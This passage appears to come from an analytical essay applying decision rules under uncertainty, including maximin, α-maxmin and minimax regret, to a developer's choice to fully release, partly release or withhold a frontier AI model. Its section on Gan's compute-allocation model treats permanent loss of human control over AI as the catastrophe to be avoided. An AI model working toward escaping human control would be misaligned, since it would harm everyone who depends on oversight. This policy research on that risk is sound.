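The first four conditions are standard, and the last two are new. If a person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or on black in urn B, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. The coin toss is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40, because each bet covers the other's bad case. Uncertainty aversion allows a person to value this kind of hedging. Ordinary expected utility theory forbids it through a stronger independence condition, in which h can be any act. Suppose someone is indifferent between red and black in urn B, and each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on red. One mixture is the coin toss and the other is the bet on red, so the stronger condition makes them equally good. Certainty independence avoids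 this because it applies only to mixtures with a constant, which cannot hedge anything.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber, in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), thinks this aversion to uncertainty may be irrational in a laboratory but much more sensible outside it. The person choosing between the urns knows that every ball is red or black. When two models of a real danger have completely different implications, probably nobody understands the process, and the truth may differ from both models, as if the urn might also contain green balls or the experimenter might not pay. This is a good argument for caution, but it supports using a wider set of probabilities at least as much as it supports judging options by the worst member of the set.

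The theorem also does not determine the set. After reading the same test results, one developer might use a range for p from 0.01% to 0.3% and another a range from 0.01% to 10%, and both could satisfy all six conditions. The conditions justify the form of the rule, but the developer still has to justify the range by other means. This is sometimes possible in medicine. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, use maxmin expected utility to choose treatments and derive the set from observational data and stated assumptions about what causes what, but a developer has no comparable data on catastrophes.

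With a probability range of 0.01% to 10%, the lowest expected utilities are −91 for full release, −4.6 for limited release and 0 for withholding. A developer who follows the rule therefore withholds the model, as under maximin. Unlike under maximin, evidence can change the decision by bringing the upper end of the range below one of the break-even points.

The lower end of the range for p has no influence, because none of the three options does better in the dangerous state than in the safe one. Each option therefore has its lowest expected utility at the highest value of p, and only evidence that excludes high values matters. About 52 comparable releases without a catastrophe would put p below 5.7% with 95% confidence, compared with about 675 to put it below 0.44%. In both cases, the earlier releases would have to be as risky as the new one.

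### When a rival releases anyway

The example has so far assumed that withholding the model carries no risk. Now suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, and defenders could use the developer's model to find and repair weaknesses. Withholding still has a payoff of 0 in the safe state, but its payoff in the dangerous state is now −200, because the rival's model does damage that the defenders could have reduced.

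| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Lowest expected utility, p from 0.01% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −1000 | −91 |
| Limited release | 6 | −100 | −4.6 |
| Withholding | 0 | −200 | −20 |

Both worst-case rules now favour limited release. Rejecting withholding here requires no special rule, because limited release is better than withholding in both states and so dominates it.

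The two rules lead to different choices when the loss from withholding is smaller. If withholding scored −70 in the dangerous state, its worst outcome would still be better than the −100 of limited release, so a developer using maximin would withhold. A developer using maxmin expected utility would choose limited release, which scores −4.6 compared with −7 for withholding. The difference arises because maximin leaves out the benefits of limited release in the safe state. Under maxmin expected utility, those benefits add 5.4 to the score of limited release even at a 10% probability of danger.

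Often the developer will not know what the rival will do. The dangerous state then splits in two, one with a rival release and one without, and the worst outcome of withholding is −200 even if the rival is very unlikely to release. Maximin, which people adopt for its caution, can therefore recommend releasing a model because of a remote possibility, and a company that wants to release has an incentive to raise that possibility. A regulator who uses maximin should ask for evidence about rivals as well as about safety.

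The variant also assumes that vetted defenders can keep the total damage down to 100 despite the rival. Suppose they can't, and the rival's model does 200 of damage whatever the developer decides. If limited release adds another 100, its outcome in the dangerous state is −300, and a developer following maximin withholds the model after all.

### Harsanyi's objection and the conditions for maximin

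The best-known dispute about maximin concerns justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should choose as if by maximin. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the New York job. Harsanyi thought it absurd to let an unlikely event determine a decision no matter how small its probability.

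He proposed that people facing Rawls's problem should instead assume an equal chance of occupying every position in society and maximise average utility. A developer who applied this idea by giving "safe" and "dangerous" a 50% chance each would get expected values of −495 for full release, −47 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so his alternative to maximin also leads to withholding. The result also depends heavily on how the developer counts states. If the developer divides "safe" into seventeen kinds and gives all eighteen states equal probability, limited release has the highest expected value.

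The Chicago example is less damaging in the case of a release, because a traveller can look up how often planes crash. Rawls himself did not recommend maximin for everyday choices. He named three features that make it suitable, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned them into conditions for precaution in 2006, adding a fourth:

1. The decision maker has no probabilities, or good reason to distrust the available ones.
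2. The decision maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

A frontier release comes close to meeting the first condition. But a developer who can defend the claim that the probability of catastrophe is at most 10% has some information, which maxmin expected utility uses and maximin ignores.

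The second condition is much harder to meet. Withholding the model secures a minimum of zero, and the gains above that minimum include the company's revenue and whatever the model contributes to science or medicine. Few developers or patients would call those gains unimportant. Comparing the gain of 6 with the possible loss of 100 only restates the break-even probability of 5.7%. Calling the gain too small to matter therefore assumes that p is not far below 5.7%, but under the first condition nobody knows p.

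Full release satisfies the third condition, since a loss of 1000 is clearly unacceptable. But Rawls's case for maximin also requires an option whose worst outcome is acceptable, and the rival variant may not have one, since limited release at −100 and withholding at −200 are both disasters. Maximin still ranks these options, but it no longer secures a satisfactory outcome, which was Rawls's reason for using it.

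Gardiner's fourth condition partly answers Harsanyi, and it excludes catastrophe scenarios for a model that cannot do anything dangerous. For a model that can, somebody has to decide how plausible a scenario must be to count as realistic, which is a rough judgement of probability. This is easier than estimating p because it requires only a yes or no, but that answer determines which option maximin selects.

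In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four situations. The first is when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. The second is when it is very improbable but so bad that even an ordinary expected-value calculation favors avoiding it. The third is when regulators face Knightian uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities. The fourth is when the distribution of harms has a "fat tail", so that extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve.

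In the first two situations, maximin gives the same recommendation as expected utility. In the first, p is known to be above 5.7%, so a developer who maximises expected utility withholds anyway. In the second, the catastrophe payoffs are a thousand times larger, as they might be for someone who counts all future generations. Withholding then has the highest expected utility for every p above about 0.006%, which covers the range from 0.01% to 10%, so the developer doesn't need to know p. The fourth situation is plausible for AI but impossible to confirm, since nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the tail.

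The remaining case is Knightian uncertainty, where a release most obviously belongs. Sunstein has not become more confident about this case. His 2024 article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists AI among the problems that may involve such uncertainty and treats maximin as a temptation. In the opening note, he describes the article's final paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

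### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst outcome and looking only at the best. Each option's score is

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision maker's pessimism. At α = 1 the rule is maximin. At α = 0 the decision maker considers only the best outcome.

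Without any range for p, the scores in the release example are 10 − 1010α for full release, 6 − 106α for limited release and 0 for withholding. These are the expected utility formulas with α in place of p. Full release has the highest score when α is below 0.0044, limited release up to 0.057, and withholding above that. A developer who refused to name a probability therefore still has to choose a number, and it determines the decision with the same break-even points as p.

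A probability describes the model, whereas α is supposed to describe the person choosing. It should stay the same from one decision to the next, so it can be checked against the person's other choices. Someone with α just under 0.057 would accept a bet with completely unknown odds even if they could lose sixteen times what they could win. Hardly anybody has that attitude in general, so a developer who uses such a low α to justify a limited release is probably presenting a belief that the model is safe as if it were optimism.

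The equivalence holds because "dangerous" is the worse state for all three options. It would fail for an option such as paying for public defences, which wastes money if the model is safe but is worthwhile if it is dangerous. The worst case for that option is the safe state, so a high α would lower its score.

*α-maxmin* applies Hurwicz's idea to a set of probabilities. An option's score is α times its lowest expected utility over the set, plus (1 − α) times its highest. With p between 0.01% and 10%, full release scores 9.90 − 100.90α and limited release scores 5.99 − 10.59α.

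| α | Full release | Limited release | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.88 | 5.78 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.25 | −15.33 | 3.34 | 0 | Limited release |
| 0.5 | −40.55 | 0.69 | 0 | Limited release |
| 0.75 | −65.78 | −1.95 | 0 | Withholding |
| 1 | −91.00 | −4.60 | 0 | Withholding |

The exact boundaries are 0.043 between full and limited release, and 0.566 between limited release and withholding. Limited release is now the choice for a wide band of ordinary attitudes, including equal weight on the best and worst cases. This is possible because the range of probabilities excludes certain catastrophe, which dominated Hurwicz's original calculation.

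Choosing α still requires a number that the evidence does not supply. In this example, choosing α is the same as choosing a probability within the range. Setting α = 0.5 corresponds to p = 5%, the ordinary average of the two ends, and α = 0.03 corresponds to their geometric mean, 0.32%. These two averages led to different recommendations earlier, and the evidence favoured neither. The rule is also sensitive to the upper end of the range, though less so than maxmin expected utility. With α = 0.5, the developer switches from limited release to withholding when the upper end passes 11.3%, compared with 5.7% under maxmin expected utility.

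α may measure more than an attitude. Farber quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who says that the weight on the worst case may reflect pessimism, the size of the threat and "any hunch about which probability might be more or less plausible". If so, two officials who use 0.3 and 0.7 cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or about how much risk the public should bear. More evidence might settle a disagreement about the model but not one about how much risk is acceptable.

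### Farber's case for α-maxmin in regulation

Farber nevertheless considers α-maxmin one of the more attractive tools for officials who have to regulate a possible catastrophe. It takes account of the upside as well as the downside without asking for detailed probabilities. The arithmetic is simple, and anyone supervising an agency can see what it did. An official needs to answer only three questions:

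1. What is the best case that is plausible enough to be worth considering?
2. What is the worst case that is worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing the two?

In Farber's example, one model of a decision gives an expected harm of $1 billion and another gives $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely each model is to be right. Leaving aside risk aversion, an official with α = 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion and compare that with other courses of action. Farber likes that the value judgement is visible rather than hidden in an expert's model, so elected officials can make it and journalists can question it.

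A sceptical regulator might trust the third question more than the first two, because its answer is openly a matter of judgement. The first two look factual, but the phrase "worth considering" leaves almost as much room for discretion. For example, moving the worst case from p = 10% to p = 20% changes the choice at α = 0.5 from limited release to withholding. The choice also depends on the best case, since α-maxmin, as Farber points out, guards against losing large benefits as well as against disaster. If a safe full release were worth 100 instead of 10, perhaps because the model speeds up medical research, full release would have the highest score for every α up to 0.91. A developer is usually best placed to describe its own model's benefits, but it also usually has the strongest interest in exaggerating them. An agency could limit this discretion by fixing α and its standard of plausibility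 before it sees any particular model.

Farber compares α-maxmin with a more general method, the *smooth ambiguity model* of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji. It has three ingredients: the expected utility of an option under each possible distribution, the weight the decision maker gives to each distribution, and a function φ that expresses their attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. The score is

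Σ (weight of P) × φ(expected utility under P).

If φ is a straight line, the decision maker does not mind the uncertainty and averages the results. If φ bends downwards, bad results count for more.

Suppose a developer thinks that p is either 0.1% or 10%, and gives 0.1% a weight of 90%. If φ is a straight line, full release scores −1.01 and limited release scores 4.84. A simple way to add aversion is to multiply every negative expected utility by a number λ greater than 1, although this puts a kink in φ where the real model has a smooth curve. Limited release then scores 5.30 − 0.46λ, so the developer prefers it to withholding until λ reaches about 11.5. But if the two values of p have equal weight, the developer withholds once λ passes 1.3.

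The weights therefore greatly affect the result, but they are probabilities of the kind the developer could not supply. Farber makes the same objection, arguing that the model suits cases in which people know all the candidate distributions and are unsure only which is correct. The model does have the advantage of separating belief, expressed by the weights, from attitude, expressed by φ, whereas α may mix the two. As ambiguity aversion grows without limit, only the lowest expected utility matters, and the model becomes maxmin expected utility.

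Farber also mentions a variant of α-maxmin that adds a third term, the expected value of the better-understood outcomes in the middle. This variant needs more information, which a developer may well have for everyday harms such as fraud. He suggests that officials use these methods to clarify their analysis, and does not claim that any of them gives the right answer in every case.

Farber wanted to change Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide for US agencies that analyse the costs and benefits of their rules. Under the 2003 version, an agency that cannot estimate how likely different outcomes are may present several scenarios, add any information that helps to judge qualitatively which is most likely, and consider doing more research. Farber objected that agencies get no guidance on how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. He proposed adapting the wording that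 agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements and adding references to methods such as α-maxmin. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, also drafted an amendment, on catastrophic and existential risks. When the budget office published a revised draft in 2023, LawAI (2023), a legal research institute, asked the office to cover such risks and to say more about uncertainty between models.

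The budget office issued a new version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025) reports that the new version dropped the default assumption that people are neutral towards risk and gave more detail on calculating certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people would accept in place of a gamble. That calculation requires probabilities, so it would not have helped when p could not be estimated. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the government, found in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the draft sometimes confused uncertainty about a rule's effects with assumptions about how people respond to uncertainty. An agency that adopted α-maxmin would risk the same confusion.

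On 31 January 2025, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 text, which the office did in February. Cordes confirms that the 2003 version remains in force, so US agencies are again using the guidance that Farber criticised.

The same order requires an agency to repeal ten existing rules for each new one, and the repeals must save more than the new rule costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this requirement has in effect replaced the cost-benefit test for new rules. An official could still use Farber's three questions to argue for a restriction on AI releases, but the benefit of possibly preventing a catastrophe would not count towards the required savings.

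## Minimising the largest regret

Maximin and α-maxmin judge an option only by its own outcomes. Savage's alternative compares those outcomes with what the decision maker could have had. The *regret* of an option in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the notation already used for maximin, Manski writes it as

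min over c in C of { max over s in S of [ max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] },

where d, like c, can be any option on the list. In the release example, the best available payoff is 10 if the model is safe (from full release) and 0 if it is dangerous (from withholding), which gives these regrets:

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
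| Limited release | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Withholding | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A developer who knows nothing about p withholds the model, as under maximin. Unlike maximin, the regret rule counts the benefits people go without as losses, so a large enough benefit can change the decision. If a safe limited release were worth more than 100 instead of 6, the developer would choose limited release, whereas maximin would still require withholding.

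Harm that the decision cannot change has no effect on regret. If thieves steal the model and cause the same catastrophe whatever the developer decided, every option has a regret of zero in that state, so the possibility of theft no longer produces a tie as it did under maximin. The same goes for a rival's model that does 200 of damage in any case. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as one reason planners of flood defences and energy systems like the rule, which they often call "least worst regret". Another is that a public body can apply the rule as a fixed procedure, without defending a set of probabilities to the firms that lose a contract.

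Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost was 0.343 when choosing the smallest worst cost and 0.329 with minimax regret. The advantage is small, and these problems, with their evenly spread random costs, have little in common with one where a single outcome is a hundred times as large as most of the others.

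### Regret over a range of probabilities

A developer who can defend a range for p can do better than compare "safe" with "dangerous". Econometricians, as Dominitz and Manski explain, usually treat the unknown state as a probability distribution. Here that means a value of p, and the payoff w(c, s) becomes the expected utility of option c at that value. An option's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so two columns are enough:

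| Option | Regret at p = 0.01% | Regret at p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Limited release | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Withholding | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |

The developer chooses limited release and would switch to withholding only if the upper end of the probability range rose to about 15%, compared with 5.7% under maxmin expected utility. About 19 comparable releases without a catastrophe would support an upper end of 15% with 95% confidence, while an upper end of 5.7% would require 52.

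The lower end matters too, because it determines how much the developer might lose by withholding the model. If new evidence raised the lower end from 0.01% to above 1.3% and left the upper end at 10%, the developer would withhold the model.

As under α-maxmin, exaggerating the benefits can change the choice. Suppose the developer claims that a safe full release is worth 100 instead of 10. The largest regrets become 10 for full release, 94 for limited release and 99.9 for withholding, so the rule now selects full release, even though the model may have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

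Another way to combine regret with a range of probabilities leads to a different choice. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, calculate the regret in each state and then take its expected value. Limited release has a regret of 4 if the model is safe and 100 if it is dangerous, so its expected regret is 4(1 − p) + 100p, which reaches 13.6 at the upper end of the range, p = 10%. The largest expected regrets for full release and withholding are 100 and 10. The developer therefore withholds, and would choose limited release only if the upper end were below about 6.2%.

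Manski's method compares the developer with someone who knows p but not whether this model will cause a catastrophe, while Halpern and Leung's compares the developer with someone who knows both. Manski's comparison suits a health service treating thousands of patients, since the planner needs to know only a treatment's success rate. The choice is less clear for a single release. If the danger lies in a fixed property of the model that better tests would have revealed, it seems fair to compare the developer with someone who knew about it. If the danger depends on chance, such as whether a capable attacker happens to try, nobody could have known in advance, and Manski's comparison is fairer. A developer who adopts minimax regret has to choose between the two comparisons before calculating anything, because with the range from 0.01% to 10% that choice determines whether the rule recommends limited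 release or withholding the model.

### Manski's case for the rule

When no option is best in every state, Manski looks for one that works fairly well in all of them. An option's largest regret is the largest shortfall, in any state, between its payoff and that of the best choice, so it measures how much the decision maker could lose by not knowing the true state. The lowest payoff, which maximin uses, combines that loss with harm that no choice could have prevented.

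Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose the evidence shows only that medical treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B cures between 30% and 90%. Maximin selects A because its lowest possible cure rate is higher, at 40% rather than 30%. Minimax regret selects B because B could be at most 30 percentage points worse than A, while A could be up to 50 points worse than B.

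Under minimax regret, a planner who can give different patients different treatments splits them between A and B. Manski's formula assigns 50/(50 + 30), or 62.5%, of the patients to B and the rest to A, which reduces the largest possible shortfall to 18.75 points. Under maximin, everyone still gets A.

This advantage doesn't carry over to a frontier model. The harm from a worse treatment grows in proportion to the number of patients who receive it, but a single attacker with access may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so giving access to only half the users may not halve the danger. The developer could instead choose at random. Choosing limited release with a probability of 93% and withholding the model otherwise would lower the largest regret, averaged over the draw, from 4.6 to 4.3. But the developer would still end up either making the limited release or withholding the model.

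Manski's analysis of test results is more useful to a developer. When a choice between two options depends on data, the regret in each state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from doing so. Suppose a developer has ruled out full release and will make a limited release only if the model passes a safety test. The test passes 5% of dangerous models and fails 20% of safe ones. Regret is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 if the model is dangerous and 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 if it is safe. Withholding regardless of the result has a largest regret of 6, so following the test is better. If the test passed more than 6% of dangerous models, withholding regardless would be better.

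Minimising the largest regret gives a standard for safety tests that does not require the probability of catastrophe. Conventional statistical practice fixes one error rate at 5% and the other at 10% to 20%, and Manski objects that it does so regardless of how serious each error would be. To apply the standard, the developer has to know how often the test passes a dangerous model, but nobody has a collection of models known to cause catastrophes on which to measure this.

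*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies what someone should believe when the quality of the data is unknown. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and sees one result from a test that could be anything from worthless to perfect. Under a worst-case rule, they would assume the test is worthless and stay at 50%. To minimise their largest regret, they should move to 75% for the hypothesis that the result favours. Regret here is the squared distance between their belief and that of someone who knows the test's quality. With enough data they will find the truth if the test is informative at all, but much more slowly than someone who knows how good it is. This is a sensible way to treat a new safety evaluation, which a developer should neither ignore nor take at face value.

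Economists have also turned to minimax regret because maximin often cannot choose between policies. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, note that in many treatment problems every policy has the same worst case. Regret distinguishes between such policies, but it can be hard to compute. With 300 patients on each of two treatments, there are more than 10^13,600 rules for turning the results into a decision, even after using the problem's symmetry to reduce the number. Their algorithm took 51 minutes to find a nearly optimal mixture of these rules. With only three options and one unknown probability, the calculation is easy.

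Manski's argument explains what the rule measures and why someone might care about it, but it doesn't show that a developer is wrong to care more about avoiding catastrophe than about missing out on benefits.

### How an option that nobody chooses can change the decision

Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, which is to keep the model in-house and pay for a large programme of public defences against models of this kind. This option has a utility of −12 if such models are safe and 200 if they are dangerous. Its expected utility is −12 + 212p, which is −11.98 at the lower end of the range and 9.2 at the upper end.

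| Option | Largest regret without the programme | Largest regret with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 91.0 | 100.2 |
| Limited release | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Withholding | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Defence programme | – | 21.9 |

Adding the programme changes the developer's choice from limited release to withholding, although the programme has a higher largest regret than either option and nothing about the model has changed. Minimax regret therefore violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding an option cannot change the choice unless the decision maker chooses the new option.

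Limited release and withholding both miss the opportunity that the programme offers, so the missed opportunity does not justify the switch between them. At p = 10%, each falls a further 9.2 short of the best option. The comparison between them changes because this raises the largest regret of limited release, which was already at that end of the range, but not that of withholding, which is at the other end.

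The effect already appears with the original three options. If the developer rules out full release, the largest regret from withholding falls from 9.9 to 5.99, and the developer switches from limited release to withholding when the upper end reaches 11.3% instead of 15%. The developer can therefore tolerate more danger in a limited release merely because full release, which has by far the largest regret, is still an option.

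Halpern and Leung give an example in which adding a reckless option makes a risky one more attractive. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten. It can carry on, which gains 10,000 in the first case and loses 10,000 in the second, or go back for new ones, which yields zero. It can also stop to check, which yields 5,001 or −4,999. Checking minimises the largest regret, at 4,999. If the robot can also take a gamble with twice the stakes of carrying on, the largest regret of checking rises to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000, so the robot should now carry on without checking.

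Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can exploit this when a planner is choosing between their projects. A company could do the same with a regulator. Suppose the upper end of the range for p is 20%, so a regulator using minimax regret would require the company to withhold the model. The company then asks the regulator to consider a further option, publishing the model's weights (the numbers anyone would need to run it), with payoffs of 20 if the model is safe and −5000 if it is dangerous. The largest regret of withholding rises from 9.9 to 19.5, while that of limited release stays at 15.2. Minimax regret now selects limited release because the company proposed a worse option that it never expected the regulator to accept.

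Comparing options in pairs doesn't avoid the problem, because the resulting preferences can form a cycle. Suppose option A is worth 3, 1 and 2 in three states, B is worth 1, 2 and 3, and C is worth 2, 3 and 1. Applied to each pair separately, minimax regret favours A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Replies to the objection

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) derives the rule from conditions on choice, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for maxmin expected utility. Stoye replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker condition, that adding an option must not change the choice among the existing ones if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. The condition does not apply to adding the defence programme or the published weights, because each is the best option in one of the states.

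The weaker condition does rule out the crudest manipulation. Shoppers often become keener on a product when a shop places a clearly inferior version beside it, which psychologists call the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that, under minimax regret, Stoye's condition implies that adding a dominated option makes no difference. A company therefore cannot help its case by proposing a limited release with worse vetting and no extra benefit. To change the result, it has to propose an option that would be best in some circumstances, and the regulator can then ask for evidence about those circumstances.

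A more ambitious reply is that regret measures a choice from a particular list of options, or *menu*, and was never meant to give each option its own score. On this view, the theory should describe what a person chooses from each menu instead of ranking all options once and for all. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) applies this approach to players in a game, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) applies it to people who learn from data. This makes the theory consistent, but a regulator must still decide which menu to use.

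Every rule that departs from expected utility violates at least one of its axioms. Halpern and Leung's comparison of the axioms shows that maxmin expected utility ranks two options the same way whatever else is on the menu, but violates the independence condition on mixtures. Minimax regret satisfies that condition if every option on the menu is mixed in the same way. Suppose a coin toss will either leave the developer's choice in place or replace it with some fixed option h. The chance of h adds the same amount to every option's expected payoff in a given state, so it cancels out when one option's payoff is subtracted from another's. The coin toss therefore halves every regret and leaves their order unchanged.

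Stoye goes further and treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity. This fits minimax regret, because with a single known p the rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility, and the other available options no longer affect how any two options rank. But ambiguity alone cannot justify the violations, because a person using maxmin expected utility can face just as much ambiguity without violating independence.

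The objection seems serious but manageable for a regulator. The regulator could publish a standard menu of options before any developer applies, and accept a new option only if someone has the money and authority to carry it out. The defence programme would then count only if a government was prepared to pay for it. This policy prevents manipulation, but the regulator's decision may still depend on an option it is going to reject.

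### A regulator who must commit before the evidence arrives

Economists have applied minimax regret to problems such as climate policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies it to frontier AI, modelling a regulator who tells an AI company how to divide its computing power among research on stronger models, research on safety, and paying customers. Without intervention, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control.

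The regulator must fix constant shares before learning how well safety research works. The shares must not reduce customers' service by more than a set amount (11.5% in the main case) or delay any advance in capability by more than a year. Gan considers 13 possible "technologies" for safety research: a baseline, nine that each change one feature, and three that combine several changes. The features include how productive the research is, whether its results still work on stronger models, whether the danger continues after the takeoff period, and whether safety research also makes models more capable, which Gan calls a spillover.

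Regret is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen division minus the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved within the same limits. Gan calculated it for 11,804 divisions. If customers can immediately use the computing power that becomes free at the end of the period, the division with the smallest maximum regret is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. The table gives the results for seven of the 13 technologies.

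| Safety technology | Probability of catastrophe without intervention | Probability with the chosen shares | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Danger continues at full strength afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
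| Spillover, and safety research benefits from growing computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Spillover, weak productivity and poor transfer to stronger models | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 |

The 75% that Gan uses as a scenario input is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates the other probabilities from it and from further assumptions. None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how dangerous each level of capability would be without further safety work. That assumption removes the hardest part of the release problem and leaves only the uncertainty about how to reduce the danger.

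Within the model, that uncertainty hardly affects the choice unless there are spillovers. In the ten technologies without them, the regulator knows in advance how much service customers will lose under each division, and roughly the same division is best whether or not safety research turns out to be productive. With a spillover, safety research also speeds up progress in capability, so customers lose less service. This would allow more safety research, but a regulator who doesn't know whether there is a spillover has to stay within the limits in all 13 technologies. Learning in advance whether there is a spillover would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

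A policy can have zero regret and still be dangerous. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen shares have zero regret only because no other permitted division does better, and they leave a 96.75% probability of catastrophe. The limits on lost service and delay determine which divisions are permitted, and looser limits would allow the regulator to reduce the danger further.

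Gan notes that differences in probability shrink when a catastrophe is almost certain, so measuring regret in another way could change the ranking. Spillover alone has a regret of 5.44 percentage points, more than twenty times the 0.24 in the last row of the table. But in both cases the regulator loses about a ninth of the available chance of avoiding catastrophe, which falls from 46.8% to 41.3% in the first case and from 2.2% to 1.9% in the second.

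## Fixed limits on risk and precautionary thresholds

Under minimax regret, a company can change a regulator's decision by proposing an option it never expects to take. A fixed limit prevents this because the regulator compares each option only with a limit set in advance, not with the other options. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used such limits. A *precautionary threshold* is a limit that forbids an activity or requires safeguards once the activity exceeds it, or once nobody can rule out that it has.

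### Three kinds of limit

A limit on AI releases can apply to the probability of a harm, to a proxy that is easier to measure, or to the evidence a developer must produce.

| Limit | Example | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cap | Release only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1% | An upper bound on the probability |
| Capability threshold | Release only if the model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen | A test, a pass mark and a reason to think that models below the mark are safe enough |
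| Burden of proof | Treat the model as dangerous until the developer rules out danger | A standard of proof |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk caps from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A developer whose only evidence was a count of past releases would need 299 comparable releases without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per release is below 1%, and about three million to conclude that it is below one in a million. A cap must also specify a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies,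 but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, in which case a 12-month cap would not cover it.

With a capability threshold, nobody has to estimate p on the day of release, but whoever sets the threshold still does. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a capable attacker tries and that the model's help is good enough for the attempt to succeed. Tests measure how often the help is good enough, and the chance of an attempt is between 2% and 20%. To keep p below 1%, the threshold would have to be 50% if the chance of an attempt is 2%, and 5% if it is 20%. A cautious developer would choose 5%, but that figure depends on a judgement about attackers that no test of the model can supply. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is an even rougher proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.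 Koessler and colleagues would use compute limits only to pick out models for closer study.

A burden-of-proof rule determines which end of the range matters. If the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere between 0.01% and 10%, a developer cannot show that it is below 1%, and a regulator cannot show that it is above 1%. A 1% limit therefore blocks the release if the developer bears the burden of proof and allows it if the regulator does. Critics object that nobody can prove a new technology safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* answers that the rule demands proof only up to some standard, though somebody has to choose that standard. The rule also affects how much evidence there is, because a developer who has to show that a model is safe has a reason to test it, while one whose models are presumed safe may prefer not to find out whether they are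 dangerous.

### A 1% cap in the release example

Suppose a regulator permits a release only if the upper bound on p is below 1%. The developer's upper bound is 10%, so full release fails. Limited release fails too, because p is the same however many people have access. A cap on p alone therefore cannot distinguish an option that might lose 100 from one that might lose 1000.

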